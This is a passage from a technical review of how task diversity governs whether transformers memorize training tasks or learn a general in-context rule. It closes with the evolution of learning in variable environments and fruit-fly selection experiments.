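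A third calculation shows how the number of tasks a network needs depends on what it can represent. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, replaced the linear targets with a curved function of $w \cdot x$ and compared two one-layer networks. The "feature learner" applies linear attention to the inputs, then passes the result through a learned curve. The "kernel learner" expands each input into a long list of fixed nonlinear features, then applies linear attention to those features. In their experiments, the kernel learner expanded 32 input dimensions into 559 features, so it had about 312,000 attention weights, compared with about 1,000 for the feature learner.

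They trained both on the same 24 tasks and measured the squared error on training tasks and new ones:

| Training sequences | Network | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Feature learner | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 36,864 | Kernel learner | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature learner | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel learner | 0.037 | 0.657 |

With enough data, the larger network does better on the tasks it trained on and much worse on others. The argument about empty directions suggests why. Twenty-four tasks can cover 24 of the feature learner's 32 directions, but only 24 of the kernel learner's 559. In the theory, the relevant ratio is $M/32$ for the feature learner and $M/559$ for the kernel learner, and adding tasks removes the larger network's advantage on the training tasks. Gu and colleagues derived their predictions with the replica method,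 a well-established but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and the predictions closely match their numerical results.

### Documents drawn from a list of topics

None of these networks can represent the memorizing predictor, so they can't be used to study the competition between storing the list and learning the general rule. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) uses a problem in which both solutions are available. A topic is a set of probabilities for the $V$ words in a vocabulary, drawn uniformly at random from all possible sets. The experimenters draw $M$ topics once, then produce each of the $N$ training documents by picking one of these topics and drawing $T$ words from it independently. Each topic is a task in the sense used here, and the problem is the same as the urn problem of Wurgaft and colleagues, with words in place of colours.

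As with the urns, the memorizing predictor identifies the stored topic and the generalizing predictor counts. If word $a$ has appeared $m_a$ times among the first $t$ words, counting gives it the probability

$$\frac{m_a + 1}{t + V}.$$

With a long enough context, recognizing the topic and counting words reach the same loss on documents from the training topics, but recognition gets there much faster. Random topics differ enough that each word reduces the odds of a wrong topic by a factor of nearly three on average, so recognizing one topic among 512 takes only six or seven words. Counting requires estimating $V - 1$ separate frequencies, and its excess loss falls only as $(V-1)/2t$.

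Cagnetta and Christensen call the memorizing predictor "specialised", because it stores the topics and not the documents of the corpus.

### The two amounts of data

The amount of data needed to learn each predictor follows from a classical rule of statistics. Fitting $p$ free parameters to $n$ observations gives a loss about $p/2n$ nats per observation above the best possible (nats are units of information based on the natural logarithm). A corpus contains $NT$ words, so $n = NT$.

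1. The list of topics consists of $M(V-1)$ free probabilities. Learning it from the corpus costs about $MV/2NT$ per word. The cost becomes small only when the corpus has many more words than the list has numbers, so the relevant scale is $N = MV/T$ documents.
2. The general rule turns $V$ word counts into $V$ predictions. Apart from the final normalization it is a linear map with about $V^2$ coefficients, and learning it costs about $V^2/2NT$ per word. The number of topics doesn't appear.
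3. Let $G$ be the general rule's advantage over guessing that all words are equally likely, averaged over the document. The rule is worth having when its cost is below this gain, $V^2/2NT < G$, which means more than $V^2/2TG$ documents.
4. The general rule comes first if its scale is the smaller one:

$$\frac{V^2}{2TG} < \frac{MV}{T} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad M > \frac{V}{2G}.$$

Cagnetta and Christensen state the last condition with "much greater than", because the steps before it compare orders of magnitude.

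They prove the first step for an ideal Bayesian learner. Its excess loss on one more document equals the information that document adds about the topics. The total information in the corpus grows as $\tfrac{1}{2}M(V-1)\log N$, so the next document adds about $M(V-1)/2N$, or $M(V-1)/2NT$ per word. No learner with the same corpus can do better on average over random sets of topics.

The second step has weaker support. It assumes that a transformer learns as if it were estimating all $V^2$ coefficients of the map, which Cagnetta and Christensen say they do not prove. A learner that treated all words alike from the start would have far fewer numbers to estimate and could find the rule sooner.

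This threshold is the number of topics above which the general rule appears at all before the list takes over, so it differs from the threshold in the crossing test. It resembles the lower threshold of about 94 for Markov chains, but it depends on how much data each solution needs, whereas the Markov chain threshold depends on which solution trains faster.

### Thirty-two words and 512 topics

The gain $G$ has an exact formula. The average loss of the counting rule after $t$ words is

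$$L_t = \log(t+V) - \frac{V}{(t+V)\binom{t+V-1}{V-1}} \sum_{n=0}^{t} (n+1)\log(n+1)\binom{t-n+V-2}{V-2},$$

and $G$ is $\log V$, the loss of a uniform guess, minus the average of $L_0, \dots, L_{T-1}$.

For $V = 32$ and $T = 128$, a uniform guess has a loss of 3.466 nats per word. Counting reduces this loss by only 0.011 nats after one word of context and by 0.316 nats after 127 words. The average reduction over all positions is $G \approx 0.232$ nats. Someone who knew the topic from the start would reduce the loss by 0.407 nats, so having to learn the frequencies from the document removes a little under half of the possible reduction.

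The general rule therefore becomes worth learning at

$$\frac{32^2}{2 \times 128 \times 0.232} \approx 17 \text{ documents,}$$

and the threshold is $32/(2 \times 0.232) \approx 69$ topics. With 512 topics, the scale for the stored list is $512 \times 32/128 = 128$ documents. Other numbers of topics change only the second scale:

| Topics ($M$) | Scale for the general rule | Scale for the stored topics |
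|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 documents | 4 documents |
| 69 | 17 documents | 17 documents |
| 512 | 17 documents | 128 documents |
| 4,096 | 17 documents | 1,024 documents |

Neither scale is an exact threshold. The penalty for learning the general rule cancels its whole gain at 17 documents and still removes about 13% of it at 128. For the list, the leading-order penalty at 128 documents is 0.48 nats, more than the maximum possible gain from knowing the topics. By that formula, the stored topics would start to outperform counting at roughly 350 to 500 documents. The formula is unreliable for so little data, but it suggests that the changeover is spread over a range of corpus sizes.

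Document length affects the threshold through $G$. In very long documents, $G$ approaches about 0.42 and the threshold is about 1.2 topics per vocabulary word. When documents are much shorter than the vocabulary, few words occur more than once, so counting helps little and the threshold rises to about $2.6\,V^2/T$.

### The match with trained transformers

Cagnetta and Christensen trained transformers with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer on corpora of many sizes. In the example above, the losses on training topics and new topics first fall together towards the loss of the counting rule. With larger corpora, the loss on training topics falls to that of the memorizing predictor, while the loss on new topics rises.

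The results also match the theory for other vocabularies, topic numbers and document lengths. When the researchers plotted the loss on training topics against $NT/MV$, the number of training words per stored number, the curves for different settings overlapped and declined at the predicted rate. The losses on new topics also rose together when plotted against $NT/MV$. The earlier improvement on new topics did not depend on $M$, and its curves overlapped across settings once the researchers divided the number of documents by the predicted scale. None of these comparisons uses a fitted constant, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for the same problem has three.

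With a 64-word vocabulary and 32 topics, the trained network matched the memorizing predictor on the topics it was trained on and did worse than a uniform guess on new ones. With 8,192 topics, it followed the counting rule on both.

The number of samples the transformers needed grew only linearly with $M$, as expected from the ideal Bayesian learner. Classical methods for recovering topics, which use how often words occur together, need a number that grows with $M^2$.

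### Does memorization have to return?

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the network inevitably leaves the general rule as the corpus grows, unless limits on its parameters or training budget keep it there. Raventós and colleagues saw no return to dMMSE above their threshold, and Gibson and colleagues attribute permanence in Markov chains to limited capacity. Linear attention never returns. Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about the learner.

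Linear attention is the simplest case. Take the two training tasks $+1$ and $-1$ from the worked example at the start. For these tasks the dMMSE estimate simplifies to

$$\hat w = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_j x_j y_j\right),$$

an S-shaped function that pushes the estimate towards one of the two stored values. Linear attention can only multiply $\sum_j x_j y_j$ by a constant. The best constant depends on the average square of $w$, which is 1 for these two tasks and also 1 for a standard Gaussian. A linear layer trained on two tasks therefore ends up identical to one trained on unlimited tasks, however much data it gets. Cagnetta and Christensen give this limitation as the reason why Lu and colleagues saw no crossover to memorization. The permanence in the linear model is real, but it tells us little about a network that could store the list.

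The Markov-chain result is compatible with Cagnetta and Christensen's because it fits the exception in their claim. Gibson and colleagues used one small network for every $M$, with too few weights to store 7,000 chains accurately. Cagnetta and Christensen chose the width, learning rate, batch size and training time separately for each corpus, and the width they chose grew with the number of topics. This removed the limit on capacity that Gibson and colleagues think creates the upper threshold.

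The regression experiment is harder to explain this way. At $2^{15}$ tasks in 8 dimensions, the list contains about 262,000 numbers, and the base model trained on about 7,800 targets for each one. In the topic problem, networks begin to store the list when the training data contains around one word per number. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because regression has different noise and a different loss, but a shortage of data is very unlikely to be why the networks stayed near ridge. A shortage of weights is not an obvious reason either, since widening the base model did not move the threshold.

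The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss, but gradient descent may not reach it in a particular network, and Cagnetta and Christensen leave training dynamics to future work. Their curves compare networks trained separately on corpora of different sizes. Each network makes repeated passes over its corpus, and the researchers keep the version with the lowest loss on fresh documents from the training topics. This procedure finds the memorizing solution if any configuration they tried can reach it. The 2023 experiment used fixed architectures and a fixed training schedule, which may stop short of a solution that exists.

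The urn experiments also suggest that training can take much longer than the time needed to see enough data. In the theory, the data needed to store the topics grow in proportion to $M$. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the number of steps before a network memorizes its urns grows faster than $M$, even though every step uses new sequences.

Turnbull and Simon also argue that return is inevitable, but for a different reason. They see ridge as a simplified dMMSE and call transience "an underfitting phenomenon". On this view, the networks above the 2023 threshold have not finished training, and their stability needs no separate explanation. Turnbull and Simon add that even the best truncation of the memorizing predictor will typically differ somewhat from the generalizing one, so a network that closely matches ridge should still show a small systematic difference from it.

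The claim of inevitable return is difficult to refute because it has an exception for constrained learners, and any network that keeps generalizing can be called constrained. A more informative test would apply Cagnetta and Christensen's procedure to regression with slightly more than $2^{14}$ tasks, retuning the width, learning rate and training time for each amount of data. If some of the retuned networks moved to dMMSE, the 2023 threshold would be a property of the architectures and schedules used in that work. If none did, even with ample width and time, the explanation would have to involve how gradient descent finds solutions, which neither calculation describes.

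## What counts as diversity, and how far the general solution reaches

The number of training tasks, $M$, does not measure how different they are. A million regression vectors that all point in nearly the same direction cover little of the task space. The experiments so far mostly drew training tasks and new tasks from the same distribution, so the new tasks resembled the training tasks. Other studies test for a broader kind of generalization by training a network on one region of the task space and testing it on another region or on a different kind of data.

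### Covering part of a sphere

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) separated the coverage of the training tasks from their number. It used regression vectors of length 1 in 10 dimensions, so every possible task is a point on a sphere. The training tasks were drawn evenly from a cap, the set of points within an angle $\phi$ of a chosen pole. A cap of 90° is half the sphere, and a cap of 180° is all of it. Every training sequence had a new vector, so only the coverage was limited.

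They trained 12 transformers, one for each cap size from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, with contexts of up to 50 examples. They tested each network on tasks at every distance from the pole. Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on larger caps did almost equally well everywhere, even at the opposite pole, which is 60° from the nearest possible training task for a 120° cap. With a noise variance of 0.25, the transition moved to about 135°.

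Goddard and colleagues located the transition by measuring how evenly a network performs across test angles. They divided the standard deviation of its error across these angles by its mean error and looked for a sharp drop in the ratio. Unlike the crossing test, this method does not show how more training would change the networks.

The angles make the missing region sound larger than it is, because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator:

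| Cap | Share of the sphere in 3 dimensions | Share in 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 25% | 6% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 105° | 63% | 78% |
| 120° | 75% | 94% |
| 135° | 85% | 99% |

In 10 dimensions, the networks needed 94% of the sphere without noise and 99% with it. But the share of the sphere alone can't explain the transition, because the transition also came at about 120° in 3 dimensions, where that angle leaves out a quarter of the sphere. Networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers had the same transition. The count-based threshold, by contrast, roughly doubled when the dimension doubled.

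The result is also odd from a Bayesian point of view. The generalizing predictor's prior covers only the cap, so for a task at the pole opposite a 120° cap, it would settle on a vector 60° away. Its squared error would be about 1, no better than predicting zero every time, but the transformer's error there was close to zero. Raventós and colleagues had found networks that generalize to new tasks from the training distribution. The transformers here also generalize to tasks outside that distribution, and Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would describe them.

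With short contexts, specializing made the networks trained on narrower caps more accurate inside those caps than ordinary least squares, because their training had already provided the vector's rough direction. Networks trained on wide caps performed about as well as least squares.

Goddard and colleagues then varied number and coverage together, training 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from caps of every size. They counted an error below 1% of the largest possible error as success, and found three regions:

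- With few tasks, a network fits its training tasks but fails on new ones, even inside the cap.
- With many tasks from a narrow cap, it handles new tasks inside the cap only.
- With many tasks from a wide cap, it handles new tasks anywhere on the sphere.

The boundaries between these regions are slanted. A network needs more tasks from a wide cap than from a narrow one before it can handle new tasks inside that cap, possibly because the same number of tasks is spread more thinly over a wide cap. With 2,048 tasks, a network could generalize to the whole sphere or only to a small part of it, depending on where the tasks lay. The 2,048 can't be compared directly with the $2^{14}$ of the crossing test.

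### Directions and their strengths

Another measure of diversity is the set of directions in which the training tasks vary. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the training vectors come from two or more low-dimensional subspaces. In a three-dimensional version, every training vector would lie along either the x-axis or the y-axis. A diagonal vector between the two axes would never occur in training, but it is a combination of vectors that do, unlike a vector along the z-axis.

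For linear attention, Kwon and colleagues proved that this difference decides the outcome. With long enough contexts, the error falls to the noise level for every task in the span of the training subspaces, meaning every combination of their directions. If the test tasks are tilted out of the span by an angle $\theta$, the error is

$$q \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2,$$

where $q$ is the number of dimensions in the span. With $q = 10$, a tilt of 30° adds 2.5 to the error, and a tilt of 90° adds 10, which is what predicting zero would cost. A GPT-2-style transformer trained on two 5-dimensional subspaces in 20 dimensions behaved in the same way.

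Kwon and colleagues suggest that in-context learning seems to work outside the training distribution because the test tasks lie within this span. This cannot fully explain how transformers generalize, because the vectors in even a 15° cap span all ten dimensions, yet Goddard and colleagues' network trained on that cap failed elsewhere on the sphere. A full transformer, unlike linear attention, can learn that tasks come only from a small patch of the space. The shape of the training distribution may also matter, since Kwon and colleagues' subspaces contain each vector's opposite and a narrow cap does not.

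Diversity in this sense can also speed up training. When two subspaces share some directions, a linear attention layer learns those first and then quickly learns the rest. In an approximate calculation, this shortens the slow early stage by up to 17% compared with drawing tasks evenly from the whole span. Training is no faster if the subspaces share no directions.

Tasks can also vary strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extended the theory of linear attention to training and test tasks with different covariance matrices, $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$. One part of the error depends on how well the two match:

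$$e_{\text{misalign}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal{K}).$$

The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ has the same principal directions as $C_{\text{train}}$, with its largest values in the directions where the training tasks vary least. The error is therefore high when test tasks vary mainly in those directions. $\mathcal{K}$ also depends on $M$, the context length and the noise, which limit how well the layer can learn the training covariance.

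More training tasks can then make the network worse. In one example with 120 dimensions, the variance of the training tasks falls steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest. With unlimited tasks and sequences, the formula for the trained layer implies that it keeps about 80% of its estimate along the strongest direction and 3% along the weakest. This suits the training distribution, but if the test tasks lie entirely along the weakest direction, the layer discards almost all of the signal and keeps the sampling error from the other directions. Letey and colleagues found that as $M$ grows, the error can rise on such poorly matched tasks while it falls on well-matched ones.

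When $M$ is small, training on tasks that are more concentrated in the strongest directions can work better than training on the test distribution, because the layer learns a few important directions well instead of many badly. The advantage fades as $M$ grows.

Letey and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention. Their measure of the match had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the transformer's errors on different test distributions. Two simpler measures reached 0.98 and 0.96, so the experiment shows that the match matters but gives little reason to prefer their formula.

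### Scrambled images

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) studied a wider kind of generality a year before the work on the regression threshold. Its tasks come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task uses a random matrix to scramble the pixels and a random permutation to reassign the ten labels, so that every 3 might be called a 7. A sequence contains scrambled images and labels from one task, and the transformer predicts each label from the examples before it. $M$ is the number of combinations of matrix and permutation.

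They measured how much the accuracy improved from the first prediction in a sequence to the last. As $M$ grew, the networks went through three phases:

1. With few tasks, accuracy on the training tasks was high from the first image, and further examples did not help. The scrambled pixels presumably identified the task by themselves.
2. With more tasks, accuracy rose during the sequence, but only on training tasks. The network used the examples to work out which stored task it was facing, much as the memorizing predictor does.
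3. With at least $2^{13}$, or 8,192, tasks, accuracy also rose on new tasks.

When the network was trained on many tasks, its loss stayed almost flat for a long time, about 35,000 steps in one run, before dropping suddenly. During this plateau, the network memorized small regularities in the training tasks, and its loss on new tasks rose. Some memorization came before generalization, whereas in regression the general method came first.

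More tasks made the plateau longer, and larger batches made it shorter. With small batches and too many tasks, networks were still on the plateau when training ended after 50,000 steps. Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by using the same label permutation in part of every batch. A network's chance of finding the general method thus depended on how often each task appeared as well as how many tasks there were.

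They also compared transformers with other architectures, including the LSTM, an older network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a fixed number of values. Performance depended more on the size of a network's working memory, which they call its state, than on its number of weights. A transformer's state is large because attention gives it access to every earlier example. This result is plausible because a network that learns from its context must store what it learns outside its weights.

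The hardest test used images from other datasets. The table shows the accuracy of a transformer trained only on scrambled MNIST when it classifies the hundredth image after 99 labelled examples. Chance is 10%. The comparison is an ordinary network that learns each dataset by gradient descent, updating its weights after every example.

| Test dataset | Transformer | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
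| MNIST (digits) | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR10 (colour photographs) | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The transformer had learned a learning method that worked on clothing as well as digits. It did poorly on photographs, but so did gradient descent, because 99 examples are very few for learning to classify photographs from raw pixels. When Kirsch and colleagues gave it features from a network already trained on photographs, its accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45%, although the transformer itself had still been trained only on MNIST.

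This is the widest generality in any of these experiments, but every test was a classification problem in the same format, and the method could not be applied directly to inputs or label sets of other sizes.

### Arithmetic with a finite number of tasks

In regression, the possible tasks never run out. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, used arithmetic with a finite set. Each task is a rule

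$$z = ax + by \pmod{29},$$

which means that $z$ is the remainder after dividing $ax + by$ by 29. A task is a pair $(a, b)$, so there are $29^2 = 841$ tasks. There are also 841 possible inputs $(x, y)$. With $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, for example, the input $(4, 7)$ gives $12 + 35 = 47$, so $z = 18$.

The context contains up to 32 worked examples but not $a$ or $b$. In principle, one example usually reduces the 841 possibilities to 29, and a second reduces them to one. A network with a stored list of 256 tasks would have about nine left after the first example, so it would identify a stored task sooner, but it could not answer correctly for a task outside the list.

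He and colleagues withheld some tasks and some inputs from training, which let them test for two kinds of generalization. Depending on $M$ and on the share of inputs used in training, a six-layer transformer did one of four things:

| | Familiar inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizes | training tasks only | fails |
| Generalizes to inputs | training tasks only | training tasks only |
| Generalizes to tasks | training and new tasks | fails |
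| Generalizes to both | training and new tasks | training and new tasks |

Networks began to solve new tasks when trained on at least 256 tasks, about 30% of all the tasks that exist. As accuracy on new tasks rose, accuracy on the training tasks fell, which He and colleagues take as a sign that the network had switched methods. The six-layer network later lost the ability to solve new tasks when trained on 256 tasks, as also happened in regression, but kept it when trained on 512.

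When trained on 256 tasks, a four-layer network could still solve new tasks at the end of training, but a two-layer network could not. He et al. suggest that the six-layer network reverted to memorizing because it had so much capacity.

The threshold of 256 tasks also depends on a carefully arranged training set. He and colleagues chose tasks in groups of four that formed rectangles in the grid of $(a, b)$ pairs. They included every task equally often in each batch, with the same inputs for every task. When they drew batches at random instead, the network could not learn any tasks.

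Solving new tasks on new inputs is harder. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, repeated the experiment with 32 to 512 tasks and two methods for estimating a network's uncertainty. With 256 or more tasks, their networks solved new tasks on familiar inputs, whatever share of the inputs they had trained on. They solved new tasks on new inputs only at the highest task counts, and only with a carefully chosen share of training inputs. One of the two methods, which also changes how the network trains, needed the largest shares to succeed on these. A network can therefore have a general way to infer the rule and still depend on having trained on those particular numbers.

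### Outside the family

A regression network that handles the whole sphere still does only linear regression. Kwon and colleagues found the same limit when they trained transformers on curves built from cosine waves or polynomials. Networks trained on three basic curves could learn combinations of them in context, but networks trained on only one failed on the others.

Networks also fail when something other than the task vector changes. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments by Ahuja and Lopez-Paz in which transformers failed when the distribution of inputs changed. They suspect that the training inputs in those experiments were not varied enough. When they drew inputs from a cap and tasks from the whole sphere, they found a noisier transition at about 105°. They also cite Yadlowsky and colleagues, who found that transformers mostly failed when the kind of relationship between inputs and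 outputs changed, even after training on diverse tasks.

More variety of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. Training on a million linear tasks may teach a network to handle any linear task, but it does not select for the ability to handle nonlinear ones.

### Language models

The evidence on language models is much less direct, because none of these experiments varied the number of tasks in a language model's training text. Kwon and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that in-context learning generally succeeds only on language data from the training distribution. This would fit their result on spans, but nobody has defined a span for tasks in text. Kirsch and colleagues suggested in 2022, but did not test, that language, like their biased batches, contains easily memorized tasks that help a model towards general learning.

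Theorists have begun to describe the training distribution by its shape instead of by the number of tasks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2026) develops a theory of how the distribution's coverage and its tails (how common unusual tasks are) affect the number of examples a model needs, how well it retrieves a known task and how robust it is. The theory allows for heavy tails and for sequences whose items depend on one another, both of which are more realistic for text than independent examples from a Gaussian. It does not provide a measured threshold for a language model.

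Such a threshold would be hard even to define. Translating French into English could count as one task, or as separate tasks for recipes, contracts and poems. The text is the same either way, but $M$ might differ by a factor of thousands.

A second difficulty is that some tasks in ordinary text are far more common than others, while most of the small experiments use each task equally often. If a text collection contained a million tasks, and the $k$-th most common appeared in proportion to $1/k$, the most common 750 or so would account for half of the data. A model could store those and still need a general method for the rest, so it might be below the threshold for some tasks and above it for others.

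Measuring coverage instead of number requires a way to tell how similar two tasks are. The angle between regression vectors is a natural choice, but Goddard and colleagues note that the choice is less clear for other problems, and it greatly affected their own results. They trained transformers on the outputs of small nonlinear networks with 12 parameters. The transition came at about 60° when they drew all the parameters from a single sphere, and at about 135° when they drew each layer's parameters from a separate sphere.

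The crossing test also requires new tasks and a known generalizing predictor, such as ridge, to compare against. For language, nobody has a formula for the ideal predictor, and it is difficult to prove that a task never appeared in some form in the training text. Qchohi and Rossi propose a sharp fall in uncertainty in the network's weights as a sign of generalization that can be measured without correct answers. They observed this fall in small arithmetic networks at the same task counts where new tasks became solvable. It might help detect a general method in a larger model, but it would not give a value of $M$ at which the method appeared.

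## When a changing world favours learning: models and fruit flies

Environmental variability, like task diversity, covers more than one quantity. The best action can change between generations or within one animal's life, and these changes have opposite effects on the evolution of learning. Change between generations favours learning because inherited behaviour that worked for the parents may fail for their offspring, whereas change within a life makes learning less useful because what an animal learned yesterday may be wrong today.

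### Fixed responses, plasticity and learning

Plasticity includes learning, but also inherited rules that link a condition to a trait. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* uses birds to show the difference. Many birds in temperate regions begin courting when the days lengthen, before the breeding season. Selection produced this response over many generations, and it is specific to day length and courtship behaviours. A learning animal instead forms the link between a situation and an action during its own life, from the results of what it did. For example, birds can learn to peck at a geometric shape for food, although nothing in their evolutionary past rewarded this.

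To learn, the animal has to acquire information, store it and retrieve it later, so learning can fail or use up resources at any of these stages.

### The boundary between inheriting and learning

Stephens argued in 1991 that selection favours learning when conditions differ between generations but stay regular within each one. This implies that variability alone does not predict whether learning will evolve. A minimal model shows which conditions favour it. In the model, an animal has to choose between actions, only one of which is right at any given time. A right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

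- The best fixed response always takes the action that is right most often. If that action is right with probability $f$, the average payoff is $f$.
- A learner acts on its experience and is right with probability $r$. This depends on the reliability of experience, meaning how well past events predict later ones, and on the mistakes the animal makes before it has learned.
- Learning costs $c$ in the same units, which leaves an average payoff of $r - c$.

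Learning therefore wins when

$$r - c > f .$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $c = 0.1$, the learner averages 0.7. It does better than a fixed response that is right 60% of the time but worse than one that is right 75% of the time, even though it chooses correctly more often than either.

The next table keeps the cost at 0.1 and varies the other two quantities.

| | Reliable experience ($r = 0.9$) | Unreliable experience ($r = 0.55$) |
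|---|---|---|
| Best action rarely differs ($f = 0.9$) | Fixed response wins, 0.90 to 0.80 | Fixed response wins, 0.90 to 0.45 |
| Best action often differs ($f = 0.5$) | Learning wins, 0.80 to 0.50 | Fixed response wins, 0.50 to 0.45 |

The environment at the bottom right is the most variable of the four. A fixed response is wrong half the time there, but it still does better than learning because experience is hardly more reliable than a guess. If the best action changes only once in many generations, selection can adjust the inherited behaviour between changes, which keeps $f$ high most of the time.

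Lifespan matters too. Suppose a learner guesses between two actions on its first two choices and is right 90% of the time afterwards. Its $r$ is 0.82 over ten choices but 0.70 over four.

A long-standing hypothesis predicts that species in variable climates should have more reversible plasticity, the ability to adjust a trait repeatedly during life. Burton, Ratikainen and Einum (2022) write in *Environmental change and the rate of phenotypic plasticity* that support for it remains weak and that most tests do not distinguish variable conditions from predictable ones. They also describe a simulation by Botero and colleagues in which reversible plasticity evolved only if predictability exceeded a threshold and conditions changed several times within a life. When predictability was high but change was slower, the simulated populations evolved traits that were set once, during development. When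 change was slower still, they evolved traits that did not respond to the environment.

### Why one bad generation counts for so much

The boundary compares average payoffs, but a lineage multiplies from one generation to the next. Its long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product of its fitness values over $n$ generations. Consider a specialist whose numbers double in one condition and halve in another. If the two conditions are equally common, its average fitness is

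$$\frac{2 + 0.5}{2} = 1.25, \qquad \text{but its growth rate is} \qquad \sqrt{2 \times 0.5} = 1.0 .$$

A learner with a fitness of 1.2 in both conditions has a lower average fitness than the specialist but a higher growth rate. After ten generations, five in each condition, the specialist population is back to its original size, while the learner population has grown about sixfold.

Part of this advantage comes from steady growth, not from learning. If each member of a lineage picked one of the two specialist behaviours at random, half would be right in every generation, and the lineage would grow by a factor of 1.25 each time. Biologists call this bet-hedging, and in this example a lineage that does it grows faster than one that learns.

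Because fitness multiplies across generations, the boundary between favouring learning and favouring a fixed response also moves. Suppose that in the earlier case that favoured the fixed response, with $f = 0.75$, $r = 0.8$ and $c = 0.1$, a right choice gives a fitness of 2 and a wrong one 0.5. The cost of learning is now a tenth of the difference, or 0.15. The specialists are all right in three generations out of four and all wrong in the fourth, so they grow at $2^{0.75} \times 0.5^{0.25} \approx 1.41$ per generation. If the learners make their mistakes independently, 80% of them are right in every generation and they grow at $1.6 + 0.1 - 0.15 = 1.55$, so learning is now favoured. If instead a misleading cue fools all the learners at once in every fifth generation, they grow at only about 1.33, and the fixed response is favoured again. The outcome therefore depends on both how reliable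 experience is and whether its failures affect all the learners at once.

### Flies that had to remember a bitter fruit

Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, describes an experiment in which he and Kawecki tried to imitate the conditions under which learning might evolve in nature. They kept eight populations of fruit flies under selection for 51 generations, each with this routine:

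1. For three hours, 150 flies can lay eggs on an orange medium or a pineapple medium. One of the two contains quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid.
2. For the next six hours, the flies get fresh dishes of both media without quinine.
3. The next generation comes from 250 eggs laid during the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter.
4. In the next generation, the other fruit is bitter.

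The right fruit alternated every generation, so an inherited preference that helped the parents would harm their offspring. The bitter taste always indicated the right fruit. In the boundary's terms, $f$ was 0.5, and only the flies' ability to learn and remember limited $r$. Eight control populations went through the same routine without quinine.

At the start, the quinine had no detectable effect on where the flies laid their eggs once it was gone. From about generation 15, the selected flies consistently avoided the fruit that had been bitter. Their preference without training had not changed, so they had not evolved a stronger liking for either fruit.

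The unselected control flies could learn, but slowly. Selected flies changed their preference after 45 minutes of exposure to quinine, while the controls needed 135 minutes to learn to avoid pineapple and 225 to learn to avoid orange. After 315 minutes the two groups did equally well. The selected flies also remembered for longer. Their preference was still detectable three hours after training, while the controls' preference had disappeared after two.

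Mery estimates that by generation 23 the improvement had raised geometric mean fitness by 15%. Untrained flies laid about 58% of their eggs on orange, which gives a geometric mean share of $\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42} \approx 0.49$ on the right fruit. A 15% advantage raises this share to about 0.57, so learning had evolved quickly but was still far from perfect.

Selection on one narrow problem with two fruits improved a fairly general ability to learn from unpleasant experiences. The selected flies also learned better when they had to choose between apple and tomato, and Kawecki reports that they were better at associating an odour with violent shaking. They remembered that association better than the controls a day later, though selection had never required them to remember anything for more than six hours.

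Learning can improve even faster if researchers choose which animals breed by how well they learn. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports that parasitic wasps selected this way learned better within ten generations, in all four lines. Direct selection shows that a population has the necessary genetic variation, but not whether the benefits of learning outweigh its drawbacks, because poor learners cannot compensate by laying more eggs. The flies could also have left more offspring by laying more eggs on both fruits, but they evolved better learning and the number of eggs did not change.

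### Varying change and reliability separately

Mery and Kawecki's experiment tested only one combination, in which the right fruit changed every generation and the cue was always reliable. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested the boundary between conditions that favour learning and conditions that don't. Their experiment varied both the fixity of the best action, which corresponds to $f$, and the reliability of experience (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*). After 30 generations of selection, the combination of the two determined whether fruit flies evolved learning or non-learning, as the condition $r - c > f$ implies.

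This is better evidence than a comparison of wild species. Dunlap and colleagues point out that such comparisons rest on assumptions about past environments that are often impossible to check, and that theorists use "change" to mean different things. In the laboratory, the experimenters set both quantities and observed the result.

A second experiment applied the idea of reliability to particular signals. Animals learn some associations much more easily than others, a tendency known as prepared learning. Monkeys readily learn to fear snakes but not flowers, and rats learn to avoid a sweet drink that precedes illness but not one that precedes a shock to the feet. An evolutionary reason for each case is easy to invent afterwards, and Aimee Dunlap told her university's news service, UMSL (2014), that earlier explanations were "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking".

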